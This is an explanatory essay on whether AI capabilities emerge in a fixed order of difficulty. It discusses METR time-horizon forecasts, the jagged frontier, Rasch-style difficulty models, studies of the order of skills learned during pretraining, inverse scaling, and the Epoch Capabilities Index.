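# Whether AI capabilities arrive in a fixed order of difficulty

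## What does it mean for AI capabilities to have a fixed order of difficulty?

Fixed ordering is the assumption that if task A is easier than task B for one AI model, it is easier for all models, including later ones. Better models can do harder tasks, and progress may be fast or slow, but the order of difficulty stays the same. Forecasters rely on this assumption when they predict what AI will do next from what it does now, as do safety testers when they treat success at an easier task as an early warning of success at a more dangerous one.

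Forecasters often reason that because models can do software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, day-long tasks will come next and month-long tasks after that. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a careful version of this forecast in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, from single steps of about a second to projects of up to 30 hours, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and ran models on the same tasks. They then computed each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, they projected that it would reach one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

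Progress has since been faster than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a new model's horizon at roughly 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. By November, frontier models were finishing tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

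Those errors concern speed. Each of these forecasts also includes a prediction about order: month-long tasks will come after week-long ones, and no other kind of task will come between them or fall behind them. A forecaster can be wrong about speed and right about order, or the reverse.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that AI capabilities arrive in order of difficulty may mean that the same things are hard for AI as for people (the human match). It may instead mean that the same things are hard for all models of one period, whether or not they are hard for people (a shared order). Or it may mean that the order stays the same across new generations of models and new training methods (a lasting order).

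A fixed order of difficulty must be shared across models and last over time, but it need not match the human order. If counting were harder than calculus for every model, past and future, a forecaster who knew this odd order could still use it. If the order for every present and future model did match the human one, it would also be shared and lasting, which is probably why the claims are so easily confused.

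The task-length forecast uses all three. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes humans, places all models on the same scale of tasks, and assumes that future models will progress along that scale in the same order.

### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

Moravec's paradox is the best-known case against the idea that tasks are difficult for AI in the same order as for people. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard and perhaps impossible to get them to see and move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do them without effort and underrate how hard they are. Abstract thought is recent, in his account, so people are not yet good at it and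 find it hard.

People often stretch Moravec's observation into a rule that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested this rule and that it would probably fail. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find neither group interesting and rarely discuss them, which leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ. This sample will show a reversed order whether or not tasks in general do.

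This objection to the rule seems right, and it means that nobody should forecast by reversing the human order. But a few clear mismatches are enough to show that AI doesn't follow the human order either, and those exist. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on small tasks of the kind that economists use in experiments, including adding three small numbers and counting the zeros in a large grid. A patient ten-year-old could do both. The models averaged 100% on the addition, but counting zeros was among the harder tasks for them. With an average of 100%, addition can't have been the harder of the two for any model, so the models differ from people on this pair but are consistent with each other. The study attributes the trouble with counting to known limits of the architecture, and models with the same architecture will tend to share its weaknesses.

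Narayanan's own counterexample bears on the lasting order. Recognising objects in pictures used to be a standard illustration of the paradox, but people stopped using it after performance rose sharply around 2012, when researchers ran neural networks on graphics processors. The change of method made a famously hard task tractable, but that alone does not show that the order changed, because the task may simply have been next in the order. The order changes only if a task is solved before another that had been ahead of it.

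The newer term for the mismatch with people is the jagged frontier. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* to describe how AI can do some tasks but not others that look equally difficult to professionals. The study first circulated as a working paper in September 2023, and its experiment used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked alone, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short course on how to prompt it.

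About half of the consultants developed a new shoe product through 18 small tasks, such as generating ideas, identifying market segments and writing press copy. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The other half analysed a business case using figures and interviews. In that assignment, 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and also took the course. The two assignments were designed to be similarly complex.

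The experiment shows less about the order of difficulty than its fame suggests. Dell'Acqua and colleagues pretested the assignments and adjusted them until they fell on opposite sides of the frontier, so the result shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are. They also measured people working with AI rather than AI alone, and part of the drop in performance on the business case came from consultants trusting the output too much. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether the same assignment would have been hard for others.

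Jaggedness, then, is unevenness relative to human performance. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index to measure it. For each task, the human average is subtracted from the model's score and the result is divided by the standard deviation among humans, with extreme values capped. The index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin on every task scores zero, as does one that always trails them by the same margin.

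In a worked example by Morris and colleagues, jaggedness changes while the order of difficulty stays the same. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a test of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above on mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles. The jaggedness index fell from 1.50 to 0.91, so the newer model was much less jagged, but both models were stronger at mathematics than at the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate their method, and two tasks are very few, but they are enough to show that jaggedness can change without the order changing. Two models can also be equally jagged but have opposite strengths.

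Human difficulty is still some guide to AI difficulty. Within software work, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI too. Two analyses agree on this but disagree about how difficulty increases with task length. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers difficulty from models' successes and failures on several benchmarks, finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the human time by ten.

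Averages can conceal wide variation between individual tasks, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, gives an example using tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. An agent built on GPT-5, whose time horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A ranking based on human time alone would have given all of these tasks nearly the same difficulty.

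### The simplest formal version

The claims become easier to test once ability and difficulty are numbers. The simplest way to do this is the Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and comes from the study of exams. It gives each test-taker one number, ability, and each question one number, difficulty, both on the same scale. Here the test-takers are AI models and the questions are tasks. The chance of success is

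P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It climbs towards 100% as ability pulls ahead and falls towards zero as ability drops behind.

Under the Rasch model, tasks have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. The logarithm of an AI model's odds of success on a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equals the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. When we subtract the log-odds for one task from the log-odds for another, the model's ability cancels, leaving only the difference between the two difficulties. That difference is the same for weak and strong models.

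Suppose task A has difficulty 0 and task B has difficulty 1. A model of ability 0 succeeds on A 50% of the time and on B 27% of the time. A model of ability 3 succeeds on them 95% and 88% of the time. The gap is smaller for the second model, but for both models the odds of success on A are about 2.7 times the odds on B. A model of any ability is more likely to succeed on A than on B.

The order concerns probabilities, so a model can sometimes solve the harder task and fail the easier one without refuting it. If a model tries each of these tasks once and solves exactly one, it will have solved B, the harder task, about 27% of the time. This figure is also the same at every level of ability. A newspaper story about a model that proved a theorem and then miscounted some letters is therefore weak evidence against a fixed order. Stronger evidence would be a pair of tasks where, over many attempts,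 one model consistently does better on the first and another consistently does better on the second.

METR calculates time horizons with a close relative of this formula. Kwa and colleagues set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time it takes people, then fit each AI model's time horizon and a number for how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. Because the second number varies by model and not by task, every model's fitted success rate is lower on longer tasks. The fit therefore assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, and that this order matches the human one. It can measure how quickly models progress to longer tasks, but it can't detect two tasks swapping places in the order. Kwa and colleagues note that standard exam statistics instead estimate difficulty from the test-takers' own results. *BRIDGE* uses that approach, as do scales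 such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single measure of capability fitted to scores on many benchmarks.

### Why the reliability demanded can change the order

Real tasks also differ in discrimination, which is how steeply success rises as ability rises. On a task with low discrimination, weak models sometimes succeed and strong ones still sometimes fail. With high discrimination, success goes from rare to routine over a short stretch of ability. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, describes it as how well a task separates strong models from weak ones. It enters the formula as a multiplier:

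P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

Let task A have steepness 1 and difficulty 0, and let task B have steepness 3 and difficulty 0.5. A model is equally likely to succeed at both tasks when ability = 3 × (ability − 0.5), which gives an ability of 0.75. Below that point models do better on A, and above it they do better on B.

| Ability of the model | Success on task A | Success on task B |
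|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 68% |
| 1.23 | 77% | 90% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 99% |

Which task comes first depends on the success rate required. At 50%, A comes first, because models reach that rate on A at ability 0 and on B at 0.5. At 90%, B comes first, at an ability of about 1.23 compared with 2.20 for A. The order switches at 68%, where the curves cross. Two forecasters could therefore look at the same models and tasks and correctly give different orders, because one has in mind a demonstration that works half the time and the other a product that customers can rely on.

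A steady rise in general ability was enough to make the tasks swap order between the top and bottom of the table. The tasks themselves didn't change, and nobody trained a model specially for B. This is a milder failure of fixed ordering than it may look, since anyone who knows the difficulty and steepness of both tasks can predict the swap. But it does mean that which task is easier depends on the success rate you care about.

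Rasch's followers treat equal steepness as a requirement of good measurement, and an exam board can meet it by discarding questions whose curves are steeper or flatter than the rest. Forecasters have to predict the capability they are worried about, even if its curve has a different steepness.

### Equal gains and task-specific gains

In the Rasch model, an equal gain on all tasks from training or tools does not change their order of difficulty. A gain specific to task B moves B ahead of an easier task A only if the gain exceeds the difference in difficulty between them.

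An equal gain on A and B has the same effect as extra ability, which cancels out when the two are compared. A gain on B alone has the same effect as lowering B's difficulty by that amount. If A has difficulty 0 and B has difficulty 1, a gain of 0.6 on B alone lowers its effective difficulty to 0.4, so B is still harder than A. A gain of 1.2 lowers it to −0.2 and reverses the order, so a model of ability 0 now succeeds on B 55% of the time and on A 50%. If the training also helps A, only the difference between the two gains affects the order. A gain of 1.2 on B and 0.5 on A is equivalent to a gain of 0.7 on B alone, which leaves B harder than A.

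The gains in this rule are gains in the logarithm of the odds, so percentage points can mislead. Going from 90% to 96% is a gain of almost 1, more than twice the gain of about 0.4 from going from 50% to 60%. The part of the rule about equal gains also requires equal steepness. In the example with steepness 1 and 3, a rise in ability from 0.5 to 1 takes A from 62% to 73% and B from 50% to 82%.

### Where the gains come from

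Whether the order changes therefore depends on how evenly each source of improvement spreads its gains. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes the usual exercise for language models as filling in the next or a missing word across massive amounts of text. Since the text covers nearly every subject, the gains should be broad, though not necessarily equal.

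Post-training is all later training of the same model. Some of it is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score can come from human ratings or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it passes its tests.

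Reinforcement learning is a likely cause of uneven gains, because only some tasks can be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The article covers METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). For that update, METR also had models design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful. Morris and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to measure and not a finding, that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning may make models more jagged by rewarding progress on specific goals, while more varied pretraining data may make them less jagged.

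Developers also choose which capabilities to improve. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the term "jagged frontier", argues in *The Shape of AI* that AI companies concentrate on whichever weakness is holding a system back, and that mathematical ability improved rapidly once it became an obvious barrier. If he is right, this was a deliberate, task-specific gain, and a forecaster who looked only at the earlier order of difficulty would have had no reason to expect it.

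The remaining routes leave the trained model as it is. Prompting changes only what the user or developer writes to the model, such as clearer instructions, worked examples or a request to reason in steps. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools or memory, lets it make several attempts, or divides up the work. Scaffolds too can bring uneven gains, because a tool for running code may help greatly with one task and do nothing for another.

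Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Before METR measures a model, its staff try it on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run the real test, with six attempts at each task. Every published ranking of tasks therefore applies to a model together with its scaffold and prompts. If the scaffold lacks a tool that a task needs, the task will look harder than it is, and it may suddenly seem easier relative to other tasks when someone adds the tool.

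## Do language models learn skills in the same order during pretraining?

Models are most likely to learn skills in the same order during pretraining, because even very different models are trained to predict the next piece of text, and that text comes mostly from the web. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Outside researchers can test these copies to see which skills appeared first, and these tests provide the best evidence for a fixed order.

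### Why theory predicts a shared order

As language models grow, their average prediction error falls smoothly, but particular abilities often appear abruptly. To explain both facts, Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that models learn discrete pieces called quanta, such as a fact or a procedure for adding two numbers, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some quanta reduce prediction error more than others, mainly because more of the text calls for them, and a well-trained model should learn the most useful ones first. In this account, larger models and models trained for longer learn more quanta in the same order.

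Suppose the list ranks quanta by how often the text calls for them, and that the frequency of the quantum in place k falls as a power law:

p(k) ∝ k^−(α + 1)

Suppose also that each quantum cuts the error by the same amount wherever it applies. A model with the first n quanta then makes avoidable errors only on text that needs the others. Adding up the frequencies of those missing quanta gives

avoidable error ∝ n^−α

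A model learns each quantum, or discrete skill, in a jump, but the jumps are so many and so small that the average loss declines smoothly, as researchers observe.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea that networks learn discrete skills, or "quanta", in order of how often they are useful. They used an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles, some far more common than others. Their networks made no progress on each puzzle for a while and then learned to solve it quickly. The networks learned the puzzles roughly from most to least common. The evidence from real language models is weaker. On most words, error fell at several model sizes rather than at just one, which fits the theory only if most predictions depend on many quanta. The researchers said their riskiest assumption was probably that skills are discrete.

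The other theoretical reason is simplicity bias. Networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a network to reduce its error, tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. But Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that researchers often leave "simple" underspecified, and that the complexity of a mathematical function can't be converted into the difficulty of a task. Simplicity bias is a reason to expect some common order, but a forecaster can't use it to predict whether translation comes before arithmetic.

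Neither theory refers to any particular model. A network's size affects how far it gets through the order, while the training method and text determine which skill comes next. Models trained with the same method on the same text should therefore learn skills in the same order, but different text could change that order. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 for one family of language models, which means that the 100th quantum comes up about a twelfth as often as the 10th. If a developer made text that requires the 100th quantum twelve times as common, that quantum would move up to roughly tenth place. Simplicity also depends on the text, because the simplest rule that predicts one body of text well may fail on another.

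*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantization model to the case where developers are running out of fresh text, and argues that training repeatedly on the same text creates no new rare skills. How much a larger model helps then depends on how much unique text there is.

Frequency may not fully explain the order in which models learn skills. Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent, but conceded that a hierarchy, in which some quanta depend on others, might make more sense. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model of how long each skill takes to learn. It finds that this model better fits the published result that error falls about as fast with more training as with more parameters, whereas the quantization model predicts a difference. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists further work in which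 broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Prerequisites would make the order more stable than frequency alone does. If one skill is built from another, changing the mix of text may speed up both but should rarely reverse their order.

### The Implicit Curriculum study

Liu and colleagues tested what they call the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, that real models learn skills in a shared order and learn the parts of a skill before the whole. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string of letters, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital and doing two-step arithmetic. They then chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals.

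The models came from four families with public checkpoints: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. They had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints per model, covering at most the first trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training. In the main analysis, a task's emergence point was the first checkpoint at which the model got more than 80% of the answers right.

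Every model learned early to copy and, in easy cases, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models next learned to change letters between upper and lower case, then to make plurals and "-ing" forms, then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. Many harder and composite tasks followed, and some models never learned some of them.

To compare two models, the researchers computed the rank correlation of their emergence points, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from .64 to .93, with a mean of .81 over 45 pairs of models. (The text of the study describes nine models, which would make only 36 pairs. The table of correlations includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B.)

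Under a normal approximation, a correlation of .81 means that two models learn a given pair of tasks in the same order about four times in five, compared with one in two by chance. The share is about 73% for the least similar pair of models, with a correlation of .64, and about 88% for the most similar, at .93. The order should differ mostly for tasks that emerge close together, so a forecaster could rely far more on copying coming before translation than on the order of two neighbouring tasks.

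Composite tasks emerged no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 comparisons, which is less often than the hypothesis predicts. In 19, the composite emerged before one of its parts (a weak inversion), and in 3 it emerged before both (a strong inversion). Some of the 54 may fit the hypothesis only because the model never learned the composite, since composites that involved spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero throughout.

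However, the three strong inversions all involve one simple task, naming the first letter. The study's example of that task uses a whole phrase, "the cat went up the tree", while its examples of the composite tasks use single words. Naming the first letter may therefore have been harder on its own than as a step in a composite task. If so, these inversions reflect how the researchers wrote the test and are weak evidence about prerequisites.

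Liu and colleagues also averaged each model's internal activity, task by task, at the moment before it gave a correct answer. Tasks with similar activity had similar learning curves. The researchers could use that similarity and the curves of the other tasks to reconstruct the curve of a composite task they had left out, explaining on average between 68% and 84% of its variation, depending on the model. This supports the idea that the order has a basis in how models carry out the tasks. The method can't yet forecast new skills, because it needs correct answers from a model that can already do the task.

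### How well the agreement holds up

The result depends heavily on what counts as learning a task. An absolute threshold is the same score for every model, such as 80%. A relative threshold is a fraction of the best score that a model ever reaches on the task. The table gives the mean correlation under each definition Liu and colleagues tried, and the implied share of task pairs that would keep their order. The second row covers the ten models and the others cover nine.

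| A task has emerged when the model first reaches | Mean rank correlation | Task pairs in the same order (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | .86 | 84% |
| 80% accuracy | .81 | 81% |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | .79 | 80% |
| Half of its own best score | .53 | 68% |
| 80% of its own best score | .50 | 67% |

Liu and colleagues defend the absolute threshold by arguing that a weak model can reach half its own best score without being able to do the task. For example, a model that peaks at 10% would pass a relative threshold at 5%. Their defence is fair, and most forecasters do care about when a model gets good at something rather than when it reaches half its own peak.

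But absolute thresholds may also make models' learning orders look more similar than they are. When a model never reached the threshold on a task, the researchers tied that task for last place with every other task it never learned. Two weak models that fail the same long list of tasks will therefore appear to learn in a similar order, when the similarity is only in which tasks they never learned. Relative thresholds remove most of those ties, which may explain part of the drop.

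Differences in model size seem to have affected the order of learning more than differences in training text. The two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, learned from very different mixtures, one mostly ordinary language and the other heavy on code, yet their orders correlated at .87. The smallest OLMo-2 model, with 1 billion parameters, correlated at .92 with a Pythia model of similar size from another developer, but at only .72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Shared failures may also explain some of this, but the pattern is still awkward for forecasters, who usually want to extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones.

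The study's scope is also narrow in other ways. A person could do nearly all the tasks in seconds, and frontier models surpassed this level of difficulty years ago. Liu and colleagues studied small models, and only during pretraining, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that might improve performance on some tasks more than others. The findings show that models learn elementary skills in a similar order during ordinary pretraining. Extending them to month-long software projects would require a separate argument.

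### Other architectures and other starting points

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran a broader but shallower test in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two bodies of text. Most were transformers, the design behind nearly all well-known language models, but the researchers also trained models of two rival designs, Mamba and RWKV. They measured the probability each model assigned to each word in about 78,000 ordinary sentences, rather than its performance on tasks.

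All the models went through the same phases. Early in training, a model's predictions matched how common each word is overall. Later they matched how often the word follows the one before it, then the two before it, and so on up to sequences of five words. Three simple measures (the word's frequency, the frequency of these sequences, and how close the word is in meaning to its surroundings) explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. When the researchers trained the three designs on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at .93 or higher from the 80th training step onwards.

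This is a measurable form of simplicity bias, and it shows that the common path isn't unique to transformers. The order is also very coarse. Any learner would probably discover that "the" is common before discovering which words follow "in spite of", because it sees far more examples of the first. Models that share this coarse order could still learn tasks in quite different orders.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained four models of 254 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of text. One started from scratch, and the other three were first trained on artificial symbols, one on nested brackets, one on simple algorithms such as sorting, and one on logical derivations. The logic-trained model needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model that started from scratch to reach an average of 80% on a set of Liu and colleagues' tasks. The orders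 in which the four models learned the tasks correlated at between .56 and .90. The earlier training thus changed the timing considerably but left much of the order in place. Each comparison covers only 10 to 15 tasks and one training run per model, so the lower correlations may be noise.

### Chance and irregular progress

Most of this evidence compares different models, but training the same model more than once, changing only the random numbers it starts from, shows how much of the timing is luck. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten training runs at each size. In one test, the models had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, and others of the same size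 learned it at widely different times. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, and larger models learned the skill earlier on average.

The researchers traced the luck to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of a text. A skill appeared when several of the model's attention heads, the components that carry out attention, settled into the right patterns. When the researchers copied those patterns into a checkpoint from just before the skill appeared, that earlier model could also do most of the task. A model may therefore be close to having a skill for a long time and acquire it at a somewhat random moment.

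In an artificial task made of 16 parts, different runs also learned the parts in different orders. This is weaker evidence against a shared order than it sounds, because the researchers made the parts equally complex, so there was no reason for any of them to come first. The variation in timing is a more serious problem, because when models learn two skills at about the same time, luck can decide which comes first, and one run per model can't reveal that. Larger models were more reliable, so luck may matter less in frontier models, but the largest model in the experiment had only 410 million parameters.

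Attempts to predict scores on particular tasks from a model's overall prediction error pose a different challenge. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved along a close-fitting straight line after a standard transformation. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied noisily or showed no trend.

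Seemingly minor choices about how to test models could change the results. On one question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4 when researchers measured prediction error on web text, but slower when they measured it on computer code. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

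These results concern how well small models' scores predict large models' scores, so they don't directly contradict a shared order. A task can improve unevenly and still keep its place in the order. Some of the unevenness also came from the studies themselves. One test showed no trend in a study whose models were too similar, and a clearer one in a study with a wider range of models. But tasks' curves are more likely to cross when their shapes differ, and if the number of answer choices can alter a task's curve, it can also alter the task's emergence point.

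Irregular progress can still be predictable. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the rest of a model's learning curve from the first 20%. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual fitted formula, even though the formula was given the model's true prediction error in advance. The formula's error was about four times as high on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones. The network's forecasts were more accurate when they used each task's own history, which suggests that a single measure of a model's general progress omits some information about individual tasks.

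### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Fixed ordering fails most clearly when models get worse at a task as their general ability rises, which the formula with steepness represents as a negative steepness. If models are improving at another task at the same time, the two tasks can switch places in the order of difficulty, and they can switch back if performance on the first task later recovers.

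Researchers call this kind of decline inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected examples in 2022, gave awards to eleven tasks on which larger models did worse, in tests of models with up to 280 billion parameters. One task told the model to treat numbers as text, do no computation, and give the first digit of "998+109". The right answer is 9, but a model that adds the numbers gets 1107 and answers 1.

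Google researchers soon found that many of the declines stopped in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the PaLM family of models on the eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times the computation of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance followed a U shape, falling and then recovering as model size increased, and on one it improved steadily.

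Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they do worse than guessing. In the sum above, a model would fail because it had learned to add. The largest models can ignore the distractor and follow the instructions. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the order of difficulty could reverse for a while even if the underlying skills arrived in their usual order.

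*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organisers' account of the contest, notes that performance only partly recovered on three of the tasks that Wei and colleagues called U-shaped, with the larger PaLM models still scoring below the small ones. It also predicts that larger models will probably be more susceptible to prompt injection, in which text that a model is processing contains instructions it should not follow. Prompt injection was one of the four tasks on which PaLM had not recovered, although including a single solved example in the prompt ended the steady decline on all four.

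These findings cover no model released since 2023. The contest also selected tasks on which larger models did worse, so its results can't be used to estimate how common such tasks are. More recent surveys by Lourie and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues also find some ordinary tasks on which scores fall as models grow, but mostly among models far smaller than PaLM. Scores on some of these tasks may rise again in larger models, in which case a task ranking based on small models would misplace them for large ones.

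## Can one scale of difficulty describe all models?

Developers of frontier models rarely publish checkpoints, so forecasters mostly work from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. No single benchmark covers the whole range of ability. Weak models score near zero on hard benchmarks, strong models score near 100% on easy ones, and few models have been tested on both. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale, with a number for each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. This works only to the extent that what is hard for one model is also hard for others.

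### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a scale of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which applies the exam formula with steepness to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The formula gives a model's expected score on a benchmark from one number for the model's capability and two for the benchmark, its difficulty and its slope. As with single tasks, the expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. The slope, or discrimination, is shallow when a benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty, because models then master them a few at a time.

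The researchers estimate all these numbers from the benchmark scores. They start with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at 1, and a standard algorithm then adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark.

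Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common, so missing scores matter less than one might expect. Suppose model B scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and both slopes are 1. B's capability is then 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 2 units harder. Model A, tested only on the easy benchmark, scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model C, tested only on the hard benchmark, also scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above the hard benchmark and 3 above the easy one. C is therefore 2 units more capable than A. This calculation assumes that the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks, measured on B, is the same for A and C.

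The scores determine only relative positions, so the researchers have to choose a zero and a unit. In the current version, they set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. They also estimate a range of plausible values for each number, and they include a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This version uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

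The index allows two benchmarks to switch their order of difficulty as capability rises, because their slopes can differ. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The index still assumes that the order depends on capability alone. Its formula has no term for a particular model on a particular benchmark, so two equally capable models should have the same expected score on every benchmark.

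Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing predicted scores with real ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that involve images. If so, coding tasks are harder relative to image tasks for Gemini models than for Claude models, but the order of difficulty would differ between the two families only for tasks that are close enough in difficulty.

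The estimates are also least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most results lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where many different difficulties would fit about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates these difficulties. This is a problem for forecasters, who most want to know the order of the benchmarks that no model has yet mastered.

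### Why correlated benchmarks can still change places

People often defend a single scale by pointing out that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this across 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One paragraph of Epoch's analysis swaps the last two figures, but the analysis's summary and Epoch's newsletter both give 0.79 for the same category, and one would expect similar tests to correlate more strongly.

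These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. The models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering only recent models may disagree more. Some of the correlations are also based on as few as five models.

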